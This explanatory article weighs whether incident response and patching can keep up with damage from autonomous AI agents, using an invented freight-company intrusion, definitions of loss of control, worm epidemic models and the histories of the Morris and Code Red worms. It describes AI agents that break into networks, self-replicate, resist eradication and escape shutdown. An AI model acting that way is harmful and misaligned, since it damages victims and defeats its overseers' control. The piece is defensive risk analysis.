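# Can incident response and patching outpace damage done by autonomous AI?

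## The dispute and the terms it needs

Incident response is the organised work of detecting an attack or failure in a computer system, containing it, removing its cause and restoring service. Companies and governments have done this for decades, mostly against human intruders and the programs they wrote. AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out step by step. They could break into networks without anyone directing their moves, perhaps against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Researchers disagree about whether existing response methods can cope with this. Some expect defenders to keep fixing security holes and cleaning up as they have after earlier attacks. Others think some of the harm will be irreparable before anyone notices it, and that nobody could shut down a sufficiently capable system at all.

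### An invented case

In this invented case, a freight company runs 4,000 computers and a remote-access gateway, the machine through which staff log in from home. At 02:00 on a Monday, an AI agent running on a rented server without anyone's direction finds a flaw in the gateway that its manufacturer does not know about. By 05:00 it has copied a database of 200,000 customers to a server abroad. At 06:00 it deletes the company's shared files, along with the backup copy on the same network. Then it moves on to other firms, using passwords from the company's mail and the same flaw in their gateways. By 02:00 on Wednesday it has entered twelve companies.

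Staff arrive on Monday to find empty folders, and until 11:00 they suspect a broken disk. At 17:00 the freight company disconnects the gateway and disables every account the agent has used. The manufacturer publishes a corrected version of the gateway software at noon on Tuesday, and the freight company installs it at 20:00. The slowest of the twelve firms takes nine days to install it. Early on Wednesday the hosting provider switches off the rented server, and the agent breaks into no more firms, but the customer database remains abroad. The freight company's only other backup is three weeks old, on a disk in a cupboard. Rebuilding from it takes five weeks, while clerks retype what they can of the missing records from paper delivery notes.

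At least five clocks run in this story, and they start and stop at different moments.

| Clock | Runs from | Runs until | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | The first break-in anywhere | The last new victim | 48 hours, twelve firms |
| Detection | The break-in at a given firm | Staff recognise an attack | 9 hours at the freight company |
| Containment | Detection | The attacker can do no further damage there | 6 hours at the freight company |
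| Patch installation | Release of the corrected software | Installation on the affected machine | 8 hours at the freight company, 9 days at the slowest firm |
| Recovery | Containment | Data and services work again | 5 weeks, and for some records never |

The manufacturer did well to release a patch 34 hours after the first break-in, since it had not known about the flaw. But the freight company's files were lost 30 hours before the patch existed, and installing it did not restore them. How long the recovery took depended on an earlier decision about where to keep backups. Disconnecting the gateway from the network had already stopped the damage at the company 19 hours before the patch. The patch helped the firms that the agent had not yet reached.

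Arguments about patching usually give detection too little attention. The copying took three hours, and the staff took nine to realize they had an intruder. An alarm at 03:00 might have saved most of the customer data, but no response after 05:00 could have, however fast.

### Flaws, patches, worms and backups

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software or its settings that lets someone do something the owner didn't intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or control. A patch is a software change that fixes the flaw, but it protects a machine only once it is installed there. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a patch exists, like the one in the freight company's gateway.

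Two intervals recur in the measurements. Time to exploit runs from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. It is negative when the attack comes first, as it did here by 34 hours. Time to patch ends with installation, but some analysts count from the patch's release and others from when a firm detects the flaw on its own machines, so two figures for it may cover different periods.

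A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Its early speed can be measured by its doubling time, the time it takes for the number of infected machines to double. Conventional worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, carry a fixed set of exploits. Patching the vulnerabilities they exploit has so far "sufficed to interrupt their spread", according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). The paper's experimental worm uses a language model to work out its attacks as it goes, so there is no fixed set of vulnerabilities to patch. The agent in the invented case reached into twelve firms from one rented server without copying itself, so it was not a worm, and switching off that server was enough to stop it. If it had left a working copy of itself at each firm, the hosting provider would have removed only one of thirteen copies.

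Patching also does not invalidate stolen passwords and access tokens. An intruder with a valid password can get in through a fully patched gateway, so responders have to cancel and replace stolen credentials separately. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) after an AI agent's intrusion in July. The disclosure lists this work, along with a change to the company's alarms so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

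A backup is a separate copy of data. It helps only if the attacker cannot reach it, and the owner still loses any work done since it was made. A backup also cannot undo theft, because restoring the freight company's files leaves the stolen copy abroad. For this dispute, such harm counts as irreversible because it remains after defenders have closed the flaw and removed the attacker. Deaths and the loss of data that had no backup are irreversible in the same sense.

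### The stages of incident response

Most response plans follow a sequence set out by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review of what went wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies much the same sequence to AI systems, with a separate step for verifying that the incident is real.

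Preparation covers everything done beforehand, which at the freight company amounted to the disk in the cupboard. Containment stops further spread or damage while the cause may still be present. Eradication removes every foothold or copy of the attacker. The two are easy to confuse when a network has gone quiet. Suppose the agent had created a spare administrator account at one of the twelve firms, and a program there was set to use it. If the firm reconnected on Thursday without finding the account, the attack could start again. Gruetzemacher writes that lifting containment before eradication "essentially resets the clock". He expects eradication to be hardest against a rogue AI, because such a system might prepare for attempts to remove it. A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own course against the wishes of those responsible for it and resists being stopped.

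Containment also does harm. With its gateway off, the freight company cannot take bookings from staff at home. Gruetzemacher sorts measures for AI incidents into three classes by how much harm they do. The mildest affect no more than a single data centre. The middle class restricts networks or shuts down computing clusters across a region or country. The most drastic turns off power and production, which would harm perhaps billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. He argues that the threshold for using each class should roughly match the damage the measure itself would do. This rule is sensible but hard to apply quickly, since someone must estimate the damage from both the attack and the measure while the attack is running. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman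 and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Hours spent deciding whether to trigger one delay containment.

### What "loss of control" means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more such systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The dispute is about which of these two it would be. If regaining control is extremely costly, people eventually succeed and the only question is how high the cost will be, but if it is impossible, there is no recovery to plan for. Gruetzemacher makes this distinction the top division of his scheme. He argues that costly scenarios need response plans, while the only useful work on impossible ones is to change infrastructure beforehand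 so that regaining control becomes costly but possible.

This wording is recent. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), referred to AI systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still does. The 2026 edition's definition depends instead on what regaining control would require, even if responders can see how to do it. For example, if engineers could certainly stop an AI system by cutting the power to a continent, they would have a clear path to regaining control, but the system would still fit the 2026 edition's definition.

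The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a third definition, under which control is lost when an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted outcomes. The freight company's case arguably meets the last of those conditions, because nobody can undo the copying of the database. It fails the 2026 Report's test, because a hosting provider stopped the agent by switching off one machine. Two people could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether anyone had lost control.

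Earlier writing mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a capable system either crosses or does not, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026). The paper argues instead for a scale of severity and duration, and describes one from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The lowest band covers harmful events without national-level consequences. The next is "bounded" loss of control, where the damage is severe and difficult but still possible to contain. The highest is "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent. Comparing response times makes most sense in the middle of such a scale, where a day's delay changes the outcome.

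In the Report's 2025 edition, expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control ranged from implausible to likely. The 2026 edition, published in February, said that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of it. That was before the self-replication experiments and AI intrusions of the following summer, although neither a laboratory worm nor a contained break-in meets the Report's definition of loss of control by itself.

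### The case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known statement of the more confident position. They accept that AI capabilities may increase indefinitely, but deny that capability must turn into power over the world, because people decide what an AI system is allowed to access. They therefore argue that defences belong mainly "downstream" of the model, where an attack would arrive: mail filters, access limits that give each program only what its task requires, automatic cut-offs, and systems designed so that people can reverse an action. Such defences work in the same way whether the attacker is a criminal using AI or an AI system acting on its own. AI also helps defenders. A software maker can continuously search its own code with the same tools an intruder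 would use, "finding and fixing vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them", and Narayanan and Kapoor point to Google's use of language models in testing open-source software. Their overall policy is resilience, which they define, following earlier legal scholarship, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They assume that some attacks will succeed and aim to limit the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that misbehaviour by one AI agent in control of almost every consumer device might cause "catastrophically widespread data loss". They see this concentration as the real problem and recommend decentralisation, recalling how worms flourished in the 2000s when so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They treat an AI agent that "escapes" and copies itself as a case of misalignment, where an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent. They call catastrophic misalignment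 a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is.

### The case for irreversibility

Those who take the opposing position also cite worms, but they stress how hard worms are to stop once released. Every infected machine can infect others, so unplugging one does little once there are thousands, and a clean network can be reinfected from a neglected one. If the spreading program is an AI agent that can choose new targets and change its methods, the usual remedy of patching a known set of vulnerabilities becomes much less effective. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) states that after an agent has left its original infrastructure and begun to replicate, "there is no single off switch". Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone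 detects the danger, and they regard firewalls and malware detection as essential but possibly insufficient.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that ordinary cybersecurity works because of three unstated assumptions. Defenders know that some of their tools, such as spam filters, are not working against them. Most attackers spend far less on any one victim than a hostile state would. And however long a hacker evades the police, the legal order that forbids hacking survives. An AI system far more capable than people could break all three assumptions, and would then resemble a foreign intelligence service more than an ordinary cybercriminal.

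Both sides can cite the history of worms. Patching has interrupted the spread of many worms, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Their opponents can reply that interrupting the spread doesn't remove every copy, though a copy surviving on a forgotten machine may do no further harm. The two sides disagree less about AI itself than the titles of their essays suggest. The AI Futures Project calls control measures "invaluable in buying us time" and grants that they might work indefinitely if AI remained limited in intelligence and initiative, but its members don't expect it to. The main disagreement is therefore over how capable the attacker will become and whether people will still be able to keep it away from money, machines and permissions by then.

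### Three claims that people run together

Someone who thinks incident response can keep up with AI may mean that fixes arrive quickly, that total damage stays bounded, or that people can always regain control. Each of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

How quickly a fix arrives depends on whether one uses the manufacturer's date or the affected firm's. In the invented case, the manufacturer acted quickly but the slowest firm did not. The speed of a fix does not by itself determine the amount of damage, as the deleted files show. Even a company with no patch available can limit the damage by unplugging the vulnerable machine and accepting the lost business.

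The claim that damage is bounded can't be tested until someone sets a ceiling, because all damage to a finite number of computers is trivially bounded. The claim worth debating is that harm stays below what a society can absorb and repair. The number of infected machines is a poor measure of that harm, since a thousand wiped office laptops may matter less than one hospital's records. Irreversible losses need to be counted separately because later repairs never reduce them.

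Regaining control can leave most of the damage in place. Gruetzemacher gives the example of a rogue agent in a data centre that creates and distributes malware exploiting numerous zero-days. Staff detect and terminate the agent, fully restoring human control, yet the damage may be large. The reverse is also possible, since hidden copies that nobody manages to remove may do very little damage. The word "always" is also hard to justify from any record of past incidents. Decades of successful containment are good evidence about attackers like the past ones, but a single exception would refute the claim, so doubters need not show that responders usually fail.

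*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more modest claim that people may recover from a loss of control caused by AI, but only if systems at every relevant level can absorb failures, reset and rebuild. Part of the question is therefore whether a country or company has spare equipment, offline backups and trained staff before an attack begins.

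## Mathematical models of the race between spread and repair

The amount of preparation needed depends partly on how fast an attack grows while people respond to it. For worms, the equations used to model infectious disease give a workable estimate of that growth, since an infected computer passes on a worm much as an infected person passes on influenza. Researchers have applied these equations to malicious software since at least 1991. The equations suit attackers that copy themselves. The agent in the freight company's case did not, so its list of victims would have grown steadily rather than doubling.

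### Vulnerable, infected and repaired machines

Take N machines that share a flaw and sort them into three groups. S machines are vulnerable but not yet infected, I machines are infected and spreading the worm, and R machines are repaired, meaning that someone has removed the worm and closed the flaw. At the start, when almost every target is still vulnerable, each infected machine infects β others per hour. Responders repair infected machines at a rate γ, so a machine stays infected for 1/γ hours on average. The groups then change as follows:

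dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The term βSI/N is the number of new infections per hour. Each infected machine causes fewer new infections as the outbreak goes on, because a smaller fraction S/N of the worm's attempts reach a vulnerable machine. The number of infected machines rises only while βS/N exceeds γ. At the start S is almost equal to N, so the outbreak dies out if β is smaller than γ, that is, if the average infected machine infects fewer than one other before someone repairs it.

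With no repair at all, γ is zero and the model reduces to the one that Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, used in 2003. The infected share i then follows an S-shaped curve:

i(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the moment when half the machines are infected. The curve rises exponentially at first and flattens towards the end, when most attempts hit machines that already carry the worm.

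*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted this curve to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, and found a β of about 1.8 per hour. By the threshold above, repair alone would have stopped Code Red only if administrators had cleaned the average infected server within 33 minutes. When the worm became active again eleven days later, the fitted rate was 0.7 per hour. The worm's code had not changed, so the paper inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had dropped to a little under 40 per cent of its earlier level. Patching before an outbreak therefore slows the worm as well as protecting the patched machines, because a worm that picks its targets at random finds fewer vulnerable ones.

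The threshold also shows how much advance patching would prevent an outbreak. If administrators need a day to clean an infected machine, a worm as fast as Code Red dies out only when at least 1 − γ/β of the machines, or 97.7 per cent, are already immune. Moore and colleagues raised a similar objection to earlier work on computer viruses, which had shown that limited defences suffice below a critical infection rate. Unlike those viruses, worms do not need people to pass them on, and they spread many orders of magnitude faster, while people repair machines at about the same speed as before.

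The equations treat every machine as equally able to reach every other, which is false in a network with firewalls. They also describe only an average outbreak. In 100 simulated runs of a worm like Code Red, Moore and colleagues found that it had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines after four hours on average, but 80 per cent in the run at the 95th percentile, because a few extra chance infections early on speed up all later spread. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) adds to the standard models a state in which an infected machine lies dormant, and the resulting model matched recorded WannaCry traffic much better. This model still has a threshold that depends on the ratio of the infection rate to the recovery rate.

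### What a delay costs

Early in an outbreak, S/N is close to one, so the number of infected machines grows as e^((β − γ)t) and doubles every d = ln 2/(β − γ) hours. A delay of T hours therefore multiplies the number of infections by 2^(T/d).

The WannaCry worm of 2017 infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours, before a researcher activated a switch in its code that largely stopped it. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), put the worm's doubling time at around 1.2 hours. At that rate, six more hours would have allowed five more doublings, bringing the total to about 7.4 million machines. With a doubling time of one day, six more hours would have added only 19 per cent.

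The two WannaCry figures are inconsistent with steady growth from a single machine. Doubling every 1.2 hours for seven hours multiplies infections by only 57, so the worm either began with about 4,000 infected machines or spread faster at first. This matters little for projecting forward from 230,000 infections, but the projection does assume a constant doubling time.

Halstead and Righetti extended it to the point where the worm would run out of machines. They assumed a constant doubling time, no kill switch, damage proportional to infections, and no patches on any of the roughly 400 million Windows computers that WannaCry could have attacked. The last column below is a separate calculation that starts from the same figures but applies the S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 400 million.

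| Extra hours of spread | Infections (Halstead and Righetti) | Damage (Halstead and Righetti) | Infections on an S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230,000 | $2 billion | 230,000 |
| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion | 729,000 |
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion | 2 million |
| 6 | 8 million | $66 billion | 7 million |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion | 22 million |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion | 63 million |
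| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion | 148 million |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion | 205 million |

Halstead and Righetti call this model simple and unreliable, and they think its upper-end damage estimates are too high. One reason is that they expect the spread to slow substantially once the worm has infected a third to a half of the vulnerable machines. The last column shows the same slowdown, but this saturation hardly changes the first eight hours.

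Their other reasons apply earlier. A longer attack gives defenders more time to disconnect and patch machines. An attacker could reduce that time by delaying visible damage until the worm had spread widely, though such a worm would be harder to write. Halstead and Righetti judge that saturation and defender response together make damage above $200 billion less plausible. They also doubt figures above $100 billion because damage does not necessarily rise in proportion to infections. A company may have to close when a tenth of its computers fail, so losing the rest adds less damage, and cleaning 100 million machines may cost much less than 100 times as much as cleaning one million.

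The insurer Lloyd's reached a similar range using a different method. In its scenarios, a global worm infected tens of millions of machines and caused losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. However, that worm arrived by email and needed someone to open a file, whereas WannaCry spread without any user action. Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case WannaCry could have done damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017, and that better security may make such damage harder to cause today.

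One of their assumptions errs in the other direction. They keep the doubling time at 1.2 hours even though they assume nobody had installed the patch. With more unpatched machines, a worm that searches at random would have found victims faster, as Code Red did in July compared with August.

### Reaction time and coverage

Staniford and colleagues also asked how fast a worm could become if its author planned the spread carefully. In their simulation of 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that searched ten times as fast as one like Code Red finished in under an hour. One that also began with a prepared list of targets and divided up the search took roughly 15 minutes. They separately estimated that a small worm carrying a nearly complete list of targets could infect almost all of them in less than thirty seconds, too fast for any response that waits for a person to decide. They were equally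 worried about a slow worm that hides in ordinary traffic, which they thought could take over more than ten million machines. Reacting quickly is of little use against a worm like that until someone has noticed it.

Moore and colleagues then calculated how good a defence would have to be. For the 360,000 machines that Code Red could infect, they compared two ways of containing the worm without repairing anything. Under address blacklisting, every defended machine ignores traffic from addresses known to be infected. Under content filtering, machines or network equipment drop any message containing the worm's recognisable code. Reaction time covers detection, warning everyone and switching on the block. They counted containment as completely effective if, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

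With every machine defended, blacklisting had to act within 20 minutes and filtering within two hours. The 20-minute limit follows from the model, in which an infected machine makes ten attempts per second at random across the internet's 4.3 billion addresses and so finds one of 360,000 vulnerable targets about every 20 minutes. If blacklisting takes longer than that, the average infected machine has already infected another before it is cut off. Filtering allows more time because once the first copy is captured, filters can block all the others, including those on machines not yet known to be infected.

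Both responses must start sooner against faster worms. At 100 attempts per second, keeping infections to 10 per cent required blacklisting within 3 minutes or filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts per second, even filtering had to begin within about two minutes.

Those results assume that the defence is deployed everywhere. Moore and colleagues also modelled the routes between networks and found that, with partial coverage, some infections were unavoidable. If the customers of three quarters of all networks filtered their traffic, Code Red would still reach over a quarter of the vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers would hold it below 5 per cent, because so much traffic passes through those companies. But even if the top 100 providers, which covered 99.7 per cent of routes between networks, all reacted in less than a second, a worm making 100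 attempts per second would infect at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines through the remaining routes.

These figures describe the internet of 2001. Firewalls and automatic monitoring have improved since, so the exact minutes shouldn't be applied to a present-day attack. Content filtering's advantage over blacklisting is probably more durable, but it depends on all copies of the worm looking alike. Moore and colleagues noted that if every copy looks different, each needs its own filter and the advantage disappears. A worm that uses a language model to devise a new attack for each target could come close to this case. Defenders would then need to block behaviour the copies have in common, such as unusual connections, or cut off infected machines individually within the shorter time that blacklisting allows.

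### Discovery, patches and installation

Containment gives defenders time for repair. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the race that follows a flaw's disclosure, which it splits into writing a patch, installing it and writing an exploit. It leaves out the time needed to launch the exploit, because attackers can already do that quickly without AI.

For 78 per cent of the flaws in their data, the patch existed before disclosure. For the rest they fitted a curve with many quick patches and a long tail of slow ones. Installation was slower. If u is the share of machines still without an available patch after t days, they used:

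u(t) = e^(−t/144)

This means half the machines have the patch after about 100 days. The share of machines open to attack on a given day is the share without the patch multiplied by the probability that an exploit exists. For flaws disclosed before their patch was released, this share peaked at 41 per cent on day 55 and was still 8.5 per cent after a year.

Installation dominates these curves because it takes much longer than writing the patch. The fitted model gives averages of about 29 days to write a late patch and 144 to install it. An AI system that wrote every patch instantly would therefore save 29 days, while one that made installation five times faster would save 115. Instant patch-writing also made relatively little difference in Lohn and Jackson's simulations. Instant exploit-writing left every machine exposed at the start, but faster installation still made the period of exposure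 much shorter. Installation is hard to speed up because some machines cannot be taken out of service and many firms want proof that an update won't break anything.

The 100-day figure comes from a 2015 study and later measurements differ, but Lohn and Jackson did not intend precise forecasts. Their result depends on installation being the longest delay, and it would weaken if AI helped people install patches much faster.

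AI may also increase the number of flaws that need patches. Lohn and Jackson modelled the rate of discovery as R = Ct^(−α), where C is the initial speed and α measures how quickly discoveries slow down. When α is above one, the total number of flaws found approaches a limit. When it is below one, the searcher keeps finding flaws until the software has none left. Simple automated testing, which feeds a program randomly altered inputs, had an α of 2 to 4, while people competing for rewards had an α of about 0.4. An AI system that searched like those people but ten times faster would help a software maker clear out flaws before release. A more creative system with a lower α could keep finding new flaws for years, and users would have to install a patch for each one found after release before attackers exploited it. With Lohn and Jackson's example values, though, the creative system's weekly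 discoveries overtake those of the faster system only after about 600 weeks.

### Adding harm that repair cannot remove

The models so far count infected or exposed machines, and both numbers can return to zero. Irreversible harm cannot. To see the difference, add a running total H to the epidemic model. This is an illustration rather than a published model:

dH/dt = hI

Each infected machine causes h units of permanent harm per hour, for instance by destroying files that have no backup. The equation has no negative term, so H never falls. Faster repair lowers I, which slows the growth of H.

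Suppose the number of machines infected by a worm doubles every 1.2 hours, and each infected machine destroys one irreplaceable file per hour. Responders notice the worm when 10,000 machines are infected and immediately stop it from spreading, but each infected machine keeps destroying files until someone cleans it.

| Response | Files lost before containment | Files lost afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
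| Cleaning takes 24 hours on average | 17,300 | 240,000 | 257,300 |
| Cleaning takes 12 hours on average | 17,300 | 120,000 | 137,300 |
| Cleaning is instant | 17,300 | 0 | 17,300 |
| Cleaning takes 24 hours, containment comes 6 hours earlier | 540 | 7,500 | about 8,000 |

Faster cleaning prevents most of the loss in this example, so repair can reduce irreversible harm. But even instant cleaning still leaves 17,300 files permanently lost. Containing the worm six hours earlier would save more files, even if cleaning were slow, because the earlier containment divides every total by 32.

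The result changes if a machine suffers its whole loss at or soon after infection. H is then proportional to the number of machines ever infected, and cleaning a machine helps only by preventing it from infecting others. The theft at the freight company was close to this case. Backups and limits on access still help, because they reduce the harm per infection.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) reports a related result from a model in which a defender divides money between finding flaws and repairing them after a break-in. In its numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten a break-in without making it less likely. The paper studies attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document, so its numbers do not transfer to worms. But the result still matters for harm done in the first minutes, which a shorter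 break-in would not prevent.

### When the attacker changes flaws

The basic model treats a repaired machine as permanently immune, which is reasonable for a worm with one exploit. But Staniford and colleagues report that Nimda, a worm from September 2001, used at least five ways of spreading. An AI agent might also look for new ones while it spreads.

If an attacker can exploit five flaws and each patch is on 90 per cent of machines, only 59 per cent of machines have all five patches, assuming that machines miss each patch independently. Neglected machines tend to lack several patches at once, so the true share would probably be between 59 and 90 per cent. Even 90 per cent is well short of the 97.7 per cent that would have kept a worm like Code Red from spreading widely.

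Fresh flaws can also make repaired machines vulnerable again. Suppose this happens to each repaired machine after 1/ω hours on average. The equations for vulnerable and repaired machines become:

dS/dt = −βSI/N + ωR

dR/dt = γI − ωR

If β is greater than γ, the outbreak no longer dies out but settles at an infected share of (1 − γ/β) × ω/(γ + ω). With Code Red's initial spread rate, one day to clean a machine and a new flaw every 30 days, about 3 per cent of machines are infected at any time. Halving the cleaning time halves that share to about 1.6 per cent. Under the earlier assumption of steady harm per infected machine, H still rises indefinitely at a constant rate, half as fast as before.

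The infection still dies out when γ exceeds β, however often the attacker changes flaws. Since γ can include disconnecting a machine as well as patching it, responders who isolate infected machines quickly enough can stop the spread without knowing which flaw the attacker used. But isolation interrupts the services those machines provide, and responders must first find the infected machines, which is harder if the attacker tries to hide.

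How long an attacker could keep switching between flaws depends on the supply of flaws. Majumdar and Chavan proved that defenders eventually block every attack in a finite set if three conditions hold: each open attack has at least some fixed chance ε of discovery in each round of testing, every discovery leads to a working repair, and later updates do not undo it. For N attacks, the chance that any remains after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 attacks and a 1 per cent chance of discovery per round, 991 rounds, or 2.7 years at one round a day, give 95 per cent confidence that none is left. If the set keeps growing without limit, for example as developers add features, defenders can eventually block each particular attack and still have another open at every moment, which helps an attacker who needs only one.

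More effort in finding flaws could eventually favour defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. They found that, for cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws, growing investment helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

A simplified version shows why this can happen. Suppose attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p, and the defender closes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use a share p(1 − p) of the flaws. This share rises until p reaches 1/2, then falls to zero as p approaches 1, because the defender has closed almost every flaw the attacker finds.

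Late or missing patch installation can prevent this outcome. If each side finds a share p of the flaws, but only a share q of the defender's discoveries are patched on the target machine in time, the attacker can use p(1 − qp) of the flaws. When q is 0.8, this usable share peaks when each side finds 62.5 per cent of the flaws, then falls to 20 per cent when both find every flaw. When q is one half or less, the usable share never falls, so better searching by both sides keeps helping the attacker.

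A large software company that updates its own servers automatically may have a q close to one, while a small firm with old equipment and no security staff may have a q well below a half. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag behind in security, predicts that AI will relieve the shortage of skilled operators that has limited the number of attacks. The same AI tools could therefore make the large company safer and the small firm easier to break into.

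## Internet attacks that were stopped within hours or days

Models of worms leave out the attackers' mistakes and aims, which played a large part in how real outbreaks ended. The Morris worm of 1988, Code Red in 2001, Slammer in 2003 and WannaCry in 2017 each did most of its spreading in two days or less. Microsoft had released a patch before each of the last three outbreaks began. A worm that stops by itself is no evidence of responders' skill, so what stopped each worm matters more here than how quickly it stopped.

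### The Morris worm, 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet, which then had about 60,000 machines. The worm could infect only two types of computer running a particular family of Unix, the operating system then common at universities. It exploited a programming mistake in "finger", a service that provides information about users, and a testing option in the mail program sendmail that many administrators had left on. It also guessed weak passwords and used logins that one machine accepted from another without a password. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, the computer scientist Spafford reconstructed the response from mail and postings of the period, so some clock times are approximate.

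| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wed 2 Nov, 17:00 | The worm runs on a machine at Cornell |
| 21:00 | Staff at Stanford find it |
| 22:04 | It enters Berkeley's gateway, where two people soon notice an unusual load |
| Thu 3 Nov, 05:54 | Keith Bostic at Berkeley mails out a patch for sendmail |
| 11:30 | The Defense Communications Agency cuts the mail links between the military and research networks |
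| 14:50 | Purdue finds that machines with the sendmail patch have caught the worm again |
| 19:19 | Bostic sends patches for sendmail and finger, which arrive corrupted |
| Fri 4 Nov, 11:00 | The links between the two networks reopen |
| 17:20 | Bostic sends the final patches |
| Tue 8 Nov | Most machines are back on the internet |

The first patch came 13 hours after the worm's release, and the complete set came after 48. Poor communication caused much of the delay between them. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the worm's attack on the finger program by 08:07 on Thursday, but his colleagues did not read his message for more than 12 hours. Andy Sudduth at Harvard, whom Morris had phoned, posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm at 03:34, but the overloaded network took well over a day to deliver them. Spafford (1991) pointed out in *The Internet Worm Incident* that sites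 that disconnected for protection also cut themselves off from the fixes. SRI, a research institute in California, shut down more than 120 machines at noon on Thursday and found that between a third and a half of them had the worm.

By the estimates Spafford cites, the worm affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10 per cent of the internet. It disrupted service for several days but damaged no files, according to *The internet worm*, an analysis of its decompiled code. Most of the disruption came from multiple copies running on the same machine, which slowed or crashed it. Each copy was supposed to check for others so that surplus ones would quit, but one in seven skipped the check. The overload also led people at Berkeley to notice the worm. If the worm had kept to one copy per machine, it would have done less harm that week and taken longer to find.

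Responders deserve most of the credit for ending this outbreak. Participants at a meeting held the following Tuesday by the US National Computer Security Center concluded that, with no formal system for such emergencies, the worm had been stopped so quickly almost entirely because Unix programmers knew one another. Eradication took much longer than containment. More than three weeks later, some sites were still offline because of doubts about their security, and monitoring equipment recorded the last infection attempt in early December.

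### Code Red, 2001

The security firm eEye disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's web server software on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July but spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy work through the same list of addresses. New copies therefore kept attacking machines that earlier ones had already attacked.

A version without this mistake began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked it in *Code-Red* by recording attempts to connect to unused internet addresses, which no one had a legitimate reason to contact. They counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new infections a minute.

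The spread then ended because the worm's author had programmed infected machines to stop looking for victims at midnight UTC and start flooding the White House website with traffic. Administrators patched, restarted or blocked a few machines during the day, but most kept looking for victims until the last hour before midnight. The flood failed because the worm's code contained the numeric address of the White House server instead of its name, and the webmaster, who had received a warning, changed the address, as the news site SpaceDaily reported.

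Patching did little to stop Code Red on 19 July. The worm was stored only in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it but left the machine vulnerable. Attacks were so frequent that many machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports that Microsoft's own update site was infected.

The worm was due to resume spreading on 1 August, and the news media warned people about it. From 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the previously infected addresses every day to see whether owners had patched them. The number of patched machines grew by an average of only 1.5 per cent a day until the end of the month. When the worm returned, 32 per cent had the patch, and the worm infected about 275,000 addresses by midnight. The patched share then rose to 64 per cent. Staniford and colleagues found that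 the worm spread more slowly in August, which implied a larger fall in the number of vulnerable servers than the patching figures did, perhaps because some owners had switched off or shielded their web servers instead of patching them.

Many owners probably did not know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning local time and fell in the evening, which suggests that many were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Patching rates also varied widely between countries. By 14 August, 66 per cent of the tested machines in the United Kingdom had the patch, but only 13 per cent of those in China did.

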